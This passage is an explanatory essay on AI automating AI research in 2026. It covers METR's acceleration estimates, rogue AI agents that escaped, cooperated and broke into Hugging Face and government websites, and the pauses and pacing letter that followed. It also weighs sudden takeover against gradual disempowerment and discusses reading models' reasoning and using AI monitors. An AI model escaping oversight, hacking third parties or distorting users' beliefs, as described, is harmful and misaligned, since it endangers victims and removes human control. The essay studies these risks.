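In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic measured this itself and sells Claude. The figure also measures only who wrote the code, not who made the decisions. A person who rejects two versions of a program from Claude and accepts the third has written none of the code but has decided what the company will use.

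METR later examined the broader question of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check available, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have sped up by less than 20% without AI's help.

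Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to square with research going only 1.9 times as fast, but both figures could be roughly right if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose it makes half the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone. The overall gain is then

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8.

Anthropic has also found that human review of Claude's code has become the slowest part of the process. The reviewers are still needed for now, and METR found that human researchers still control the work and use AI mostly as an assistant. But the delay gives Anthropic a reason to automate the reviewing, and METR sees signs that fully autonomous AI contributions will soon play a larger role.

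Outside the AI companies, the evidence is thinner. In Anthropic's data on how businesses connect Claude to their systems, nearly eight in ten interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Automated here means that the business had Claude do a task instead of helping a person do it. About 44% of the traffic involved coding. The data cover only firms that already use Claude in their systems, so they can't show how much work the wider economy has handed over to AI.

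Individuals can also hand over their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of the chatbot distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases each day. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably, so user complaints would be a poor warning system.

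None of these figures shows disempowerment, because none shows that people could no longer take the work back. Anthropic's programmers have given up typing code and, if anything, have more influence over the world than they did two years ago. Companies have also shown that they can do without their newest systems for a while. Anthropic postponed full internal use of one of its models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

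That disadvantage may deserve more attention than the share of code AI writes. If taking work back gets harder every year, people are becoming more dependent on AI even while they remain free to stop using it. A figure of 80% doesn't measure that difficulty. A company could estimate it by having one team work without AI for two weeks each year and recording what the team could no longer do.

### How people responded

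The break-ins quickly led to action. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training. At the start of September, Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some of its training. OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing what its agents had done on government websites. Three days later it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers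 had raised safety concerns.

Governments did less. Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that week to share information on the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The handover has also drawn a response, mainly from people inside the companies. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow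 development later, so that society would have time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", as quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), but they didn't ask for a slowdown yet.

OpenAI endorsed the letter as an organization. In its statement, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

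The letter is about AI doing AI research, a subject that worried people before the attack. Anthropic had asked for a verifiable worldwide means of slowing or pausing development in June, before anyone had heard of the attack. But the letter came out a week after OpenAI admitted the attack, and CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a reaction. As with Reagan and *WarGames*, something vivid gave people who were already worried an audience. We can't tell how many would have signed without the attack.

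Companies took longer to limit the handover itself. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

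Fourteen days is short compared with the initial wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a law, as set out in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of research for a third of the time before the next one arrived, and staff could use the previous model meanwhile. A 60-day wait would last longer than the interval between models, so no model could help to make its immediate successor more capable. UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier.

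Others think the measures fall well short even of preventing a takeover. Lifland (2026), one of the people behind *AI 2027*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks the two countries would have to agree on the slowdown. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR interprets Anthropic's policy as setting a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research and thinks the company has already crossed it.

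### Two readings

Someone who always took takeover stories seriously could say that 2026 proved them right. The agents escaped, cooperated and attacked strangers, and companies turned out to need much of what they had prepared for a takeover, such as reading models' reasoning. That is a fair answer to anyone who called the danger ridiculous. These events should make people think a sudden takeover is more likely than they thought in 2025.

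The 2026 break-ins do not make gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and the state, any less likely, because it produces no incidents for us to count. Someone who thought it 50% likely that this was happening should still think so after reading about the break-ins, since she would have read the same news either way. One of the METR investigators wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get," but gradual disempowerment may never produce a warning shot.

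The other reading is that the dramatic danger once again got the attention. The dates support it, since OpenAI stopped training within hours in September, while Anthropic took at least five months to restrict Claude's part in research after reporting that Claude wrote most of its code. But a break-in also has a victim, a culprit and a machine that somebody can turn off. Any company whose software had hacked a stranger would have to act, whether or not fiction had influenced its staff. The handover has no victim who could report it, and most of the people closest to it like the results.

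Amodei's essays are also hard to reconcile with the reading. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the speed of AI progress as his first reason for wanting to slow down and the Hugging Face attack as his other. He was acting partly on a trend in his own company's data, so he wasn't responding only to vivid events.

A narrower version of the second reading still holds. The letter and the essays warn about one kind of handover, in which AI takes over the job of improving AI, because it could suddenly become too fast to control. This is the plot of *AI 2027*. The handover of accounts, administration and ordinary programming to AI prompted no letter from the same people and no waiting period. Amodei's principles for legislation apply only to the companies that build the most advanced models. In September he did list "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI,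 but according to NDTV Profit he would spend the time gained on security, testing, and making models safer and easier to understand.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came closer to describing the slow danger in an essay published on the same day as Amodei's. They argue that an AI that follows instructions could still become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions, and that AI development has to preserve human agency. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that obedience isn't enough. But Altman and Brockman propose limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and a model well below any such limit could still do most people's jobs.

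The signatories know the research, and AI that improves itself may be the more urgent problem, so this pattern can be explained without fiction.

The measures against break-ins may even speed up the handover. OpenAI now requires software to read the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and it eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. This makes sense, because agents act too fast for people to supervise each one. The METR and Redwood investigators had the same difficulty with more than a thousand very long records, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and accounted for perhaps 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. They had no practical alternative in six days, and they checked some of the results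 themselves. As the records get longer, people will be able to check a smaller share of them.
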